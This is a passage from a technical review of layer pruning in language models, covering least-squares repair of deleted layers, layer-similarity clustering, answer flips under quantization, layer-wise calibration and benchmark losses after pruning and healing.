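Removing neighboring layers together is especially damaging, so the best choices without repair were spread out. With four or more pairs removed, every optimal set consisted of two or three separate runs of layers, and the best single block had a perplexity 18% to 588% higher than the optimum. Simple one-shot scoring, which ranks layers by the damage from removing each one alone, sometimes did badly too. With four pairs removed, its choice was 33% worse than the optimum in Qwen3-1.7B and 581% worse in Gemma-3-4B. These results limit Kim and colleagues' conclusion that elaborate search adds little.

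Su and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a repair that needs no further training of the model. For each run of deleted layers, the repair multiplies the output of the last MLP before the gap by a matrix $T$, fitted by least squares:

$$T = \arg\min_T \; \|M T - (H - Y)\|^2 + \lambda\|T\|^2$$

$M$ contains the MLP's outputs on sample text, $Y$ the stream just before the MLP adds to it, and $H$ the stream after the deleted run of layers in the intact model. The last term keeps the entries of $T$ from growing too large. The fitted $T$ makes the stream after the gap resemble what the deleted layers would have produced, and engineers can fold $T$ into the MLP's existing weights.

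| Model | Layers removed | Intact perplexity | Best set without repair | Same set, repaired | Best set with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 12 of 28 | 26.5 | 229.2 | 80.2 | 76.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 12 of 34 | 32.0 | 93.5 | 64.1 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 of 32 | 13.7 | 84.2 | 44.1 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8 of 40 | 15.0 | 23.1 | 25.6 | 19.1 |

With repair, the best layers to remove became one continuous block, or a block and one other run, because a single matrix can compensate for the loss of several neighboring layers together. Separate repairs work less well together because each is designed for a network that is otherwise intact. In Qwen3-14B, repairing the set of layers that was best to remove without repair raised perplexity.

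This may help explain why deleting consecutive layers worked well for Gromov and colleagues, who healed the model afterward, while Chen and colleagues found that deleting a seven-layer block without healing severely damaged Llama-3-8B. Which layers look redundant thus depends on the repair as well as the test. A linear map also recovers a good part of what the deleted layers contributed, though even the best repaired Llama-3.1-8B had more than twice its original perplexity.

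### Where similar layers lie

Redundancy also seems to be distributed differently in different model families. In *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the vectors entering every pair of layers. They summarized each model with a locality score, the negative base-2 logarithm of the average similarity. A high score means that only nearby layers receive similar vectors.

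| Model | Locality score | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.149 | 0.45 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.941 | 0.52 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.926 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.685 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.644 | 0.64 |

Similar layers were mostly close together in Llama but spread across much of the depth in the Qwen models. The pruning method, LoRP, uses the score to decide how many clusters of similar layers to form, from two for Llama-3.1-8B to four for the Qwen models. It first removes the most typical layer of each cluster, then removes more layers from whichever cluster's remaining layers are most similar to each other.

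With seven layers removed and no healing, LoRP kept Qwen3-8B's average perplexity at 27.9, against 262.7 for ShortGPT and 13.7 for the intact model. The gain was smaller in Llama-3.1-8B, with 42.0 for LoRP and 67.2 for ShortGPT. Distributing the deletions helped more in Qwen3-8B because its layer similarity was more spread out. That spread may also explain why Kim and colleagues' search algorithms chose such different layers to remove from Qwen3-8B, since many sets of layers could be about equally dispensable.

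Similarity is still only a rough guide to which layers can be removed. Removing the seven layers LoRP chose from Llama-3.1-8B gave a perplexity of 27.9 on WikiText-2. Kim and colleagues got 14.7 by deleting each layer in turn, then removing the seven whose deletion raised perplexity on C4 the least. Both studies report the same WikiText-2 perplexity for the intact model.

Yun and colleagues caution that layers with similar inputs need not perform the same function. If the stream grows as Sun and colleagues describe, the vectors at different depths will look alike because each layer adds little relative to the stream's existing size. High similarity could therefore come from weak layers or from layers that duplicate one another.

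### Telling the explanations apart

A layer may be removable because training left it with little influence, because other layers can replace it, or because the test does not need it. Each reason predicts a different result when researchers vary the test or the set of deleted layers:

| Reason a deletion looks harmless | Same deletion on other tests | Deleting its neighbors as well |
|---|---|---|
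| Training left the layer weak | Little damage on any test, including loss | Little damage beyond what the neighbors cause alone |
| Other layers can replace it | Little damage on any test | More damage than the separate deletions add up to |
| The test does not need it | Clear damage on some tests | Depends on the test |

Changing how the model is trained would further test the first reason. If a layer is weak because of training, a better procedure should make the layer at the same position matter more and, ideally, improve the model. In Kapl and colleagues' grown models, layers at the same positions did matter more, but the models improved only in part. They did better on reasoning tasks but had nearly the same loss.

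A layer can be replaceable even when its training went well. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that loss falls in inverse proportion to depth, probably because many similar layers average out one another's errors. If so, a 32-layer model would have only about 3% more of this depth-related error with 31 layers, although every layer was doing useful work. (The calculation applies to models trained at each depth. Deleting a layer from a finished model adds a mismatch.)

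Weak training can't be the whole explanation. Even after healing, Gromov and colleagues found that loss on web text rose steadily as they removed more layers, so the deleted layers were contributing something. Deleting neighboring layers does extra damage, which suggests that nearby layers can partly replace a missing one. Qwen3-8B's results on BoolQ and ordinary text suggest that how much a layer appears to matter also depends on the test. But this evidence comes from different models and sets of layers. To find out why a particular late layer is removable, researchers would have to run all these comparisons on that layer in one model.

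None of the three reasons requires the answer to be fixed before the deleted layer. A late layer that helps determine the answer could still look redundant if a neighboring layer had the same effect, or if few questions in the benchmark depended on it. To support the claim that late layers adjust only confidence, an experiment would have to show that deleting them changes the probabilities but not the answer to any question.

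## The argument that late layers refine confidence without changing answers

The idea that a model fixes its answer partway through and uses its late layers only to adjust confidence comes from two pruning results, accuracy that holds and loss that rises. The argument has five steps:

1. When researchers remove deep layers, accuracy on question-answering benchmarks barely falls.
2. The pruned model therefore gives the same answer to each question as the original did.
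3. The intact model must therefore have settled those answers before the removed layers.
4. Removing the layers still raises next-token loss, so they change the model's probabilities.
5. The work of those layers is therefore to adjust confidence.

The statements about accuracy and loss are measurements. The other three are inferences, and each can fail even when the measurements are right.

### Where accuracy holds

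Pruning preserves accuracy in fewer cases than the argument requires. In Gromov and colleagues' experiments, MMLU and BoolQ scores stayed flat as the deleted block of layers grew, but scores on math and commonsense reasoning fell from the start. Llama-2-7B kept nearly all of its MMLU score after ShortGPT pruning but lost the ability to write summaries. When Kim and colleagues removed seven layers from Llama-3.1-8B without healing, its average multiple-choice accuracy fell by roughly 15 to 19 points.

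A defender of the argument can fairly limit it to the models and tests where accuracy holds after pruning. The conclusion then applies only to choosing among a few supplied options, and it leaves open what the same layers do when a model has to produce the answer itself.

### Answer flips

Pruning can change a model's answers without changing its accuracy. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly both before and after pruning. The pruned model may have missed 12 questions that the original got right, and gotten 12 right that the original missed. In that case, 24 answers switched between right and wrong, and only 58 were right both times. Some of the 18 answers that were wrong both times may also have changed from one wrong option to another. As many as 60 answers could switch between right and wrong without changing the score, because the pruned model could lose 30 correct answers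 and gain all 30 that the original missed.

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) measured these changes, which they call flips, after several kinds of compression. They counted only switches between right and wrong answers. Including changes from one wrong option to another would raise their MMLU figures by about 43%.

To test layer pruning, they dropped more and more of the last layers of Llama2-13B and ran it on MMLU. Accuracy changed little, but flips increased almost linearly with the number of layers dropped. Flips appeared even in the early stages of pruning, when accuracy had not changed at all. They plot this result but don't list the flip rates. All the flip rates below come from quantization, which keeps every layer but stores the weights, and sometimes the activations, with fewer bits.

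The table shows MMLU results for chat models after GPTQ, a common quantization method, reduced their weights from 16 bits to 4:

| Model | Original accuracy | Change in accuracy (points) | Flips between right and wrong | All changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 47.2% | −0.6 | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| Llama2-13B | 53.5% | −0.1 | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama2-70B | 63.2% | −0.5 | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| Yi-6B | 63.0% | −1.5 | 9.4% | 13.1% |
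| Yi-34B | 74.9% | −1.7 | 7.1% | 9.0% |

The quantized Llama2-13B has almost exactly its original accuracy, yet it answers one question in ten differently.

Quantization corrected nearly as many answers as it spoiled, even though a right answer can change to any of three wrong ones and a wrong answer has only one way to become right. Dutta and colleagues explain this balance by the top margin, the gap in probability between the best and second-best options. In Llama2-13B, the average margin on MMLU was 0.72 for right answers and 0.44 for wrong ones, so wrong answers are easier to change. Out of every 1,000 questions, quantization changed about 33 of the 535 right answers and 67 of the 465 wrong ones. About 32 of those 67 became right, so the net loss was about one question. That is nearly half of the changed wrong answers, whereas a random choice among the other options would have corrected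 a third, because the remaining options are not equally likely.

Flips were less common on easier tasks and, usually, in larger models. They were most common when the model had to reason at length. With 8-bit weights and activations, Llama2-70B's accuracy on GSM8K math problems fell only from 54.6% to 54.3%, but 14.3% of its answers flipped. On TriviaQA, where the model answered most questions correctly, only 2.1% flipped.

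The closest figures for layers come from Lad and colleagues, who found that a single layer deletion or swap changed a noticeable share of the model's top tokens. They measured this on ordinary text, not exam answers.

The best reply to this objection uses the same margins. Quantization flips answers even though it removes no layers, so a flip doesn't require losing a layer's contribution. Some of the flips after layer removal may likewise be noise, caused by a mismatch between the layers on either side of the gap that tips nearly tied answers. Flips therefore show that pruning changes some answers, but not that the removed layers had chosen the original ones.

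The balance between gains and losses supports a weaker version of the argument, that the removed layers may change many answers on MMLU without improving them on average. If those layers had mostly been turning wrong answers into right ones, removing them would have lowered accuracy. To find out how many flips are noise, researchers could compare layer removal with an equally large disturbance that leaves every layer in place, using questions with similar original margins.

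### From the pruned model back to the intact one

Even if a pruned model gave all the same answers as the original, it would still be a different network and might compute them differently.

Healing could create such a route, because it trains the remaining layers, which may learn to do what the deleted ones had done. A defender can point to models that kept their scores without healing, such as Llama-2-13B, which lost almost nothing on MMLU under ShortGPT. But the result depends on which layers are deleted. Gromov and colleagues found that deleting the layers just before the final one ruined accuracy until they healed the model, although those layers should be the safest to delete if the answer is already fixed.

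The remaining layers may also make up for missing ones without any training, as in the earlier example where two late layers each favored answer A and either one was enough. How much they can compensate depends on where the deleted block lies. In an unhealed model, the layers before the gap receive the same inputs and produce the same outputs as they did before the deletion. Only the layers after the gap can respond to the deletion or supply a contribution that the deleted layers would also have made. If the block ends just before the final layer, only the final layer can do this.

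The final layer is a problem for the argument because Gromov and colleagues kept it in their pruned models. Suppose that after layer 20 of a 32-layer model, the residual stream holds evidence for answers A and B in a part that the unembedding matrix ignores, so their logits are tied. Layers 21 to 31 change nothing relevant, and the final layer then compares the evidence and adds 2 to A's logit. Deleting layers 21 to 31 would leave every answer unchanged, even though the prediction was not settled at layer 20.

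Lu and colleagues' experiment answers part of this objection. They deleted the last eight layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the model kept most of its MMLU score with only a new output head. But the new head may have learned to make the comparison that the final layer used to make. The experiment also doesn't show whether the intact model had already turned the evidence into an answer by layer 24, which would have to be measured in that model.

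### What a rise in loss can mean

There is good evidence that removing layers raises loss. Gromov and colleagues found that loss on C4 rose steadily as they removed more layers, even after healing. Loss on a given text depends only on the probabilities the model assigns, so if the loss changes, those probabilities must have changed.

This observation doesn't establish what the layers do, for two reasons. First, part of the rise in loss comes from the mismatch that deletion creates. Chen and colleagues undid some of it by restoring the scale of the residual stream alone. Second, the loss comes from web text and the accuracy from exam questions, so a layer could change the probabilities of ordinary words without changing those of the answer letters. To connect loss and accuracy, researchers would have to measure probabilities at the answer position, on the same questions they use for accuracy.

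The last inference, from changed probabilities to confidence, fails for a simpler reason. Loss rises when a model becomes less confident in a correct token, but it also rises when a wrong token overtakes the correct one. Suppose an intact model gives the correct token a probability of 0.7 at each of ten positions. The table compares two pruned versions:

| Pruned version | Probability of the correct token | Average rise in loss | Top tokens changed |
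|---|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence everywhere | 0.6 at all ten positions | 0.154 | 0 of 10 |
| One wrong token takes the lead | 0.7 at nine positions, 0.15 at one | 0.154 | 1 of 10 |

The loss is the same in both cases, so it cannot tell a change of confidence from a change of answer.

In practice, models whose probabilities change more also tend to change more of their answers. Dutta and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the output distributions of the original and quantized models on MMLU. Across models and quantization methods, its rank correlation with flips was 0.981. These models still had all their layers, so layer pruning could produce a different pattern, but nothing in the result suggests that large changes in probability usually leave the answers unchanged.

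A defender of this argument could look only at questions on which the pruned model kept its top answer, and measure how the probability of that answer changed. This would be useful for learning how confidence changes when the answer stays the same. But it could not show that the late layers don't change answers, because the selection excludes every question on which removing them changed the answer.

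### Accuracy and calibration layer by layer

Layer readouts avoid the problems of a pruned network because they use the intact model. In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) gave four 32-layer models MMLU questions without worked examples and used the logit lens to decode the probabilities of the answer letters after every layer. From these they calculated accuracy, ECE and the maximum calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy in the worst bin.

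The table gives the layers at which each model's curves turned. Joshi and colleagues count from 0, so layer 31 is the final layer:

| Model | Accuracy starts to rise | Accuracy levels off | ECE rises | ECE falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 22 | 25–26 | 26–28 | 29–31 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15 | 17 | 25–28 | 28–31 |
| Mistral-7B | 16–17 | 24 | 24–28 | 28–31 |
| Llama-2-7B | 24 | 27 | 25–27 | 28–31 |

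In Phi-2, accuracy on humanities questions stayed near the 25% expected from guessing until about layer 22, then climbed and leveled off by layer 26. Over the next few layers, the decoded predictions became overconfident and expected calibration error (ECE) rose. ECE then fell in the layers closest to the output, while accuracy hardly changed. Joshi and colleagues call this last stretch the confidence correction phase, and they found it in all four models.

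Of the studies here, this one comes closest to the argument's conclusion, and it also answers the objection about the final layer. Since a logit lens readout at a given layer matches the output of a model cut off there, one could delete the last five layers of Phi-2, or the last 14 of Llama-3-8B, without healing and lose little MMLU accuracy.

That seems to contradict Gromov and colleagues' result that deleting the layers just before the final one ruins an unhealed model. A possible explanation is that they kept the final layer, which then received a residual stream unlike any in training and corrupted an answer that was already readable. If so, the model failed because of this mismatch, not because it lost anything the deleted layers had computed. But the two studies used different models and prompts, so this needs a direct test on one model.

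The readouts are also limited as evidence for early answers, because a flat accuracy curve can hide answers that change between layers, just as it can hide differences in answers between models. If 12 of 100 answers went from right to wrong between layers 26 and 31 and 12 others went from wrong to right, Phi-2's curve would look the same. Ruling this out would require counting the questions whose top letter at layer 26 was already the final one.

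The timing also differs between models. In Llama-3-8B, accuracy leveled off at layer 17, but ECE did not begin its late rise until layer 25. The layers in between may affect ordinary text, or MMLU probabilities in ways that neither measure shows clearly, but they don't fit a simple two-stage process of selecting an answer and then correcting its confidence. In Llama-2-7B, ECE began to rise while accuracy was still climbing, so overconfidence was growing while the answers were still forming.

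Another problem is that a layer may be removable even when the answer is not readable before it. Gromov and colleagues could remove about half of Llama-2-7B's layers, mostly late ones, before MMLU accuracy collapsed. The removed block probably includes some of the layers where Joshi and colleagues first saw accuracy rise. Either the answer was present earlier in an encoding that the logit lens misses, or healing let the pruned model find it another way.

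An encoding mismatch could also affect the calibration curves. The lens decodes the overconfident distribution at layer 28, but the intact model never outputs it. Belrose and colleagues showed that the lens is systematically biased toward some tokens, so the rise and fall of ECE may partly reflect how well each layer's encoding matches the unembedding matrix. Repeating the measurement with the tuned lens would help show how much.

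The correction phase was much less clear on other tasks. On judgments of grammar, cause and effect, movie sentiment and truthfulness, Phi-2's accuracy rose gradually up to about layer 28. Joshi and colleagues say this makes it hard to separate better confidence from better answers. The late layers were improving answers on those tasks, contrary to the claim that they refine confidence without changing answers.

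### Pushing on confidence directly

Joshi and colleagues also tried to change confidence by intervening in the residual stream. They took the change made by each of Phi-2's last three layers, scaled each change to length 1, and averaged the three to get what they call a calibration direction. If $A_i$ is the stream after layer $i$, the direction is:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=29}^{31} \frac{A_i - A_{i-1}}{\|A_i - A_{i-1}\|}$$

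They then added a small multiple of this vector to the stream while the model ran:

$$A_i' = A_i + \eta\,\hat{c}, \qquad \eta > 0$$

In Phi-2, this lowered both expected and maximum calibration error without harming accuracy. A direction calculated from the humanities questions also worked on the other MMLU subjects and on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

Joshi and colleagues tried to find and apply similar directions in the other three models, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, but got no consistent improvement. The correction phase did appear in all three models' readouts. The researchers conclude that the phase may be general while models differ in how they encode confidence.

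Even the success in Phi-2 might not depend on the specific calibration direction. The model normalizes its residual stream before decoding, so lengthening the stream in a direction that doesn't affect the answer letters shrinks the differences between their logits. Suppose the stream has length 10 and gives A a logit lead of 2 over B. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 7.5 increases the stream's length to 12.5, which reduces A's lead to 1.6 after normalization. With only these two options, confidence drops from 0.88 to 0.83 and the answer stays the same, much as with temperature scaling. Many directions might have this effect on an overconfident layer. Adding random vectors of the same length would show whether the calibration direction works better than others.

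Other researchers had found neurons in the final layer that scale confidence. To see how much calibration depends on the last decoding step, Joshi and colleagues removed the 5%, 10% or 15% of components with the smallest singular values from Phi-2's unembedding matrix. Earlier work had linked these components to confidence. Accuracy stayed about the same, while ECE moved slightly up or down. They take this as a sign that calibration depends on several layers, not only the final step.

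### How much late layers build on earlier results

If late layers only adjust a prediction, they should not compute intermediate results that further layers need. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested this in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* by skipping layers, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B and mostly on just ten GSM8K problems. They chose math because it had been the most sensitive to such interventions.

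They ran each problem twice, once normally and once with layer $s$ skipped, and compared what every later layer added to the stream. If layer $l$ adds the vector $\Delta_l$ in the normal run and $\Delta'_l$ in the run with the skip, the effect on layer $l$ is the size of the difference relative to its normal contribution:

$$\frac{\|\Delta_l - \Delta'_l\|}{\|\Delta_l\|}$$

In the toy network where every layer adds half of its input, skipping the first layer cuts the second layer's contribution from 0.75 to 0.5, an effect of one third. If the second layer always added 0.75 regardless of its input, the effect would be zero. Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest effect over all tokens and problems to avoid missing a layer that mattered only occasionally.

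Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later contributions strongly, while skipping one in the second half had a much weaker effect. Yet the late layers were about as important as the others for the model's prediction at the current token. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half performs important but mostly independent computations that refine the output distribution. (Their abstract describes a smaller effect on predictions as well, but in the detailed results this applies to future tokens.)

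To test the effect on future tokens, the researchers skipped a layer only at positions up to a chosen point in the text and measured the effects after that point. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect on later positions, apart from a few layers near the output. So the late layers were not storing results for later tokens to use. However, the text stayed fixed in this test. In open generation, a late layer that changed one token would change the input for every token after it.

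They also erased information at particular depths of Llama 3.1 8B by replacing one token's residual stream with an average over many examples. On an arithmetic question, erasing a token from the problem mattered until about the middle of the network and had little effect after that. The model had apparently gathered what it needed from the question by then, but it may still have had to choose an answer.

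The contributions of later layers were also smaller relative to the residual stream, dropping sharply near the middle of the model and growing somewhat in the last few layers. In the second half, they tended to point in the same direction as the stream, and Csordás and colleagues interpret this as strengthening existing features. Although that resembles a rise in confidence, normalization cancels any uniform growth of the stream. Only uneven strengthening can change the logits, and it can change their order as well as their spacing.

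These results weaken the objection that other late layers compensate for a missing one, because layers that hardly respond to a deletion are not adapting to it. The layers could still be duplicates that each favor the same answer independently. Deleting one would then do no harm, even though the answer depended on the group. Su and colleagues found that deleting nearby layers together does extra damage, which suggests that some of this duplication exists.

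Layers that work independently of one another can still change the answer. Several layers could each add to the logit of B, and together they could make it exceed the logit of A. Csordás and colleagues measure importance for predictions as the distance between the two probability distributions, $\|y - \bar{y}\|_2$, which would not distinguish a change of answer from a change of confidence. If an intact model gives A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a shift to 0.8 and 0.2 keeps the answer and a shift to 0.4 and 0.6 changes it, but both have a distance of 0.28.

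Their own readouts suggest that answers are still changing. With the logit lens, the KL divergence from the final distribution began to fall near the middle of the model, where the overlap between each layer's five most probable tokens and the final five also began to rise sharply. If the final candidates had been in place by then, the overlap would already have been high. Some of the increase may come from the encoding becoming easier to decode, as with any logit lens result, and the overlap can change while the top token stays the same. But on this evidence, refining the distribution includes changing which tokens are near the top. Lad and colleagues' sharpening stage, in which late layers narrow the distribution, is also compatible with some answers changing.

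One might expect harder problems to use the late layers more. To check, Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance $e_l$:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_m e_m}$$

If layers 1, 2 and 3 have importance 3, 2 and 1, the score is 10/6, or about 1.7. Reversing the order of importance gives about 2.3. The researchers found no increase in the score with the difficulty of competition math problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question, though they used only 20 examples for each level.

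Another experiment may explain why deeper models have so many removable layers. Csordás and colleagues trained a linear map for every pair of layers to predict the residual stream of Qwen 2.5 14B from that of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. This suggests that the larger model spreads a similar computation over more layers, each taking a smaller step. Removing one small step may change few answers even if the steps together determine them, so removing single layers is a poor test of whether the second half of the model matters as a whole.

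### When calibration is best before the final layer

For most languages other than English, confidence matches correctness no better at the output than a few layers earlier, which is evidence against the claim that late layers refine confidence. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured calibration in eight model families and more than 100 languages in *Beyond the Final Layer*. On human translations of MMLU questions, Llama 3 had an expected calibration error of 4.6% in English and an average of 23.1% in the other languages.

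To find where the difference arose, they took the final layer's most probable answer and measured the probability each layer gave it. They treated that probability as the layer's confidence and compared it with whether the answer was right. For English, ECE fell all the way to the final layer. For many other languages, it was lowest somewhere from layer 24 of 32 onward in Llama 3, and from layer 26 of 32 onward in Aya, a multilingual model, and then rose toward the output.

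They next chose layers on one set of questions and tested them on another. The results for Llama 3, averaged over 15 languages including English, were:

| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 22.4% | 64.1% |
| Final layer with temperature scaling | 23.4% | 64.1% |
| Single best layer | 14.3% | 71.4% |
| Average of all layers better calibrated than the final one | 11.8% | 73.9% |
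| Average of layers chosen separately for each language | 6.0% | 72.9% |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% means confidence carries no information about correctness. The answers always come from the final layer, so they are the same in every row. The last layers therefore made confidence a worse guide to whether those answers were right, and temperature scaling did not restore the lost AUROC.

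Zhou and colleagues suggest that training dominated by English adapts the final layer to English at the expense of other languages. Several comparisons fit this explanation, such as the small gap between languages in Qwen3, which was trained on text in 119 languages, but none isolates the cause. Late layers do change confidence here, as the argument predicts, but they don't reliably improve it.

The improvement in English up to the final layer also looks different from the rise and fall in ECE that Joshi and colleagues found, but the two studies measured different things. Zhou and colleagues took probabilities over the whole vocabulary and gave eight worked examples in each prompt, whereas Joshi and colleagues compared only the answer letters and gave no examples. An intermediate layer that still gives much of its probability to other tokens looks underconfident when measured over the whole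 vocabulary, even if it is overconfident about which letter to choose.

The pattern also appears in written answers, though less consistently. On grade-school math problems, Zhou and colleagues selected one layer for all languages and tested it on held-out questions. Average ECE fell from 38.4% to 25.1% in non-English languages but rose from 14.8% to 17.6% in English. On open-ended factual questions, it fell only from 25.7% to 24.0% in non-English languages and rose from 15.5% to 25.0% in English.

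Some of the larger improvements in individual languages should be interpreted cautiously. In Bengali, where Llama 3 solved only 18% of the math problems, ECE fell from 66.0% at the final layer to 1.6% at layer 23. A layer with uniformly low confidence would also have a low ECE there, without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The best layer was also chosen using the same questions on which its ECE was measured.

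A study with trained probes also locates the best confidence signal before the output. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, tested five instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on factual, logical and math questions. At every eighth layer, a linear probe learned to predict from the stream $h^{(\ell)}$ whether the model's answer was correct:

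$$p(\text{correct}) = \sigma(w^\top h^{(\ell)} + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Kale trained one set of probes before the model answered and another after. For both sets, ECE was usually lowest around layers 16 to 24 and often got worse in the final layers. The best probes were also better calibrated than the confidence the models stated in words. On logic questions, for example, the probes' ECE was lower by 0.20 before the answer and 0.18 after it. On math questions, the differences were only 0.01 and 0.06.

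A probe learns from examples marked right or wrong, so its calibration is not the model's own. A low ECE at layer 20 shows that a linear map can extract information about correctness from that layer, even if the model's output never uses it. Joshi and colleagues note this difference when comparing their results with those of Deng-Bao Wang and Min-Ling Zhang (2024), who used trained probes on image classifiers and also found the best calibration in the middle layers.

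Kale's probes read the stream at the end of a prompt asking the model how confident it was, so the model's next output was a number, not an answer to the original question. The final layers may encode correctness less clearly because they are producing that number. The averages also combine models of different depths, so layer 24 is three quarters of the way through Llama-3.1-8B but only 60% of the way through Qwen3-14B. The results show that information about correctness can be easier to decode before the output, but not that the model's answer is fixed by that depth.

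## Which tasks fail first when layers are removed

Loss on web text was already rising while MMLU scores stayed flat. Loss usually tracks performance on other tasks, so the model should have been getting worse at some of them. Gromov and colleagues considered whether deep layers matter for complicated computations such as reasoning, or whenever a model has to write many tokens before it answers.

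To compare these, they removed blocks of layers, chosen by angular distance, from Llama-2-70B and ran three tests. On GSM8K, the model writes out its solution to a math word problem and a program checks the final number. On HellaSwag, the software scores four possible continuations of a short passage, and the model writes nothing. On MMLU with chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning before giving a letter as its answer.

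GSM8K and HellaSwag scores fell with any amount of pruning. Scores on MMLU with chain of thought stayed fairly flat over a range of pruning, much as they did on ordinary MMLU. Gromov and colleagues take this as initial evidence for the first possibility, since writing many tokens did not by itself make the model sensitive to pruning.

The chain-of-thought result is weak evidence, though, because the intact model scored only about 43% when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with about 69% when it chose a letter directly. The reasoning evidently wasn't helping, so damaging it may have lowered the score only slightly.

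HellaSwag is multiple choice, like MMLU, so the answer format alone can't explain why the HellaSwag score fell while the MMLU score held. But the software scores only single letters on MMLU, while on HellaSwag it scores whole continuations, where small errors on many ordinary words can add up and change which continuation scores highest. HellaSwag scores may therefore fall early for the same reason that loss on web text rises early, whether or not the task requires much reasoning.

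Removing late layers also seems to hurt HellaSwag only when more than one is removed. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) deleted single layers from Llama-3.1-8B. HellaSwag accuracy fell by up to 30 points when the deleted layer was an early one, but hardly changed when it was a middle or late one.

### Eleven benchmarks on one pruned model

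In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested more kinds of task. They removed about a quarter of the layers from four instruction-tuned models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. To heal each model, they used the intact version to generate responses to tens of thousands of instruction prompts, then trained the pruned version on those responses with QLoRA. This usually worked better than training on the dataset's own responses.

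After losing the eight layers with the lowest BI, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept about 90% of its average score on seven multiple-choice benchmarks but only 63.4% on four benchmarks that require written answers. The table lists all eleven. The last column subtracts the score expected from guessing before comparing the two models. (The intact scores follow from the pruned scores and the shares that Shrestha and colleagues report.)

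| Benchmark | Type of task | Intact | Pruned and healed | Share kept | Share kept above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | Two options | 74.0 | 76.4 | 103% | 110% |
| MMLU | Four options | 67.9 | 66.8 | 98% | 97% |
| ARC-Easy | Four options | 81.8 | 75.6 | 92% | 89% |
| ARC-Challenge | Four options | 51.8 | 45.5 | 88% | 77% |
| GSM8K | Written math | 79.3 | 60.1 | 76% | 76% |
| PIQA | Two options | 80.0 | 72.6 | 91% | 75% |
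| XSum | Written summary | 20.7 | 15.6 | 75% | 75% |
| HellaSwag | Four options | 59.1 | 48.8 | 83% | 70% |
| HumanEval+ | Written code | 54.9 | 34.8 | 63% | 63% |
| MBPP+ | Written code | 47.4 | 18.5 | 39% | 39% |
| OpenBookQA | Four options | 33.8 | 26.0 | 77% | 11% |

Guessing accounts for part of the gap between the two averages. Correcting for it lowers the multiple-choice average from 90% to about 76%, which is still above the other average of 63.4%. But after the correction, the tasks no longer divide neatly by format. HellaSwag lost a larger share of its score than GSM8K did, and OpenBookQA fell almost to chance, though the intact model was only nine points above chance on it. MMLU lost almost nothing, so it is a poor guide to how pruning affects other tests, including other multiple-choice tests.

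Among the written tasks, code failed first. These are the shares of the original score that the same Llama model kept as Shrestha and colleagues removed more layers by BI and healed it each time:

| Layers removed | XSum | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 32 | 98% | 93% | 81% | 73% |
| 3 of 32 | 96% | 93% | 76% | 56% |
| 6 of 32 | 79% | 82% | 66% | 53% |
| 8 of 32 | 75% | 76% | 63% | 39% |

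The model has to write a program that fits a description in ordinary language in MBPP+. HumanEval+ prompts include the first line of the function for the model to start from.

This order depends on which layers are removed. When Shrestha and colleagues removed two layers from the end of the same model instead, it kept 87% of its GSM8K score but only 4% of its XSum score. The order also differs between models. With a quarter of its layers removed by BI, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept 85% of its HellaSwag score, 55% of its MMLU score and 33% of its GSM8K score. Mistral-7B-Instruct kept 91% on MMLU and 7% on XSum. In all four models, scores fell more on average on written tasks than on multiple choice, but no benchmark always failed first.

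### How much training restores

Healing on general instructions may not be the best way to restore math, so Shrestha and colleagues also tried training on math alone. They had three intact models write eight solutions to every GSM8K training problem, then trained all the weights of the pruned models on those solutions. The pruned Llama rose from 0.9% to a peak of 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model. Qwen rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%, and Mistral reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1%.

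They describe this as a more favorable test than their main one, yet two of the three models did worse in it. The pruned Llama in the first table had reached 60.1% on GSM8K after QLoRA training on general instructions, so the 51.5% is not an upper limit on what a pruned Llama can relearn. Mistral had reached 18.2% with the same kind of training. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers raised the pruned Mistral to 28.5%, but further training then made it worse again.

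NVIDIA's Minitron models provide a test with far more training after pruning. In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) compressed Llama-3.1-8B to 4.5 billion parameters in two ways. One version lost 16 of its 32 layers. The other kept all 32, but they were narrower, with shorter vectors and smaller MLPs. Both versions then trained on 94 billion tokens to match the output probabilities of the original Llama, which had first been adjusted somewhat to the new data.

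| Benchmark | Original | Half the layers | Narrower layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.3 | 58.7 | 60.5 |
| HellaSwag | 81.8 | 73.2 | 76.1 |
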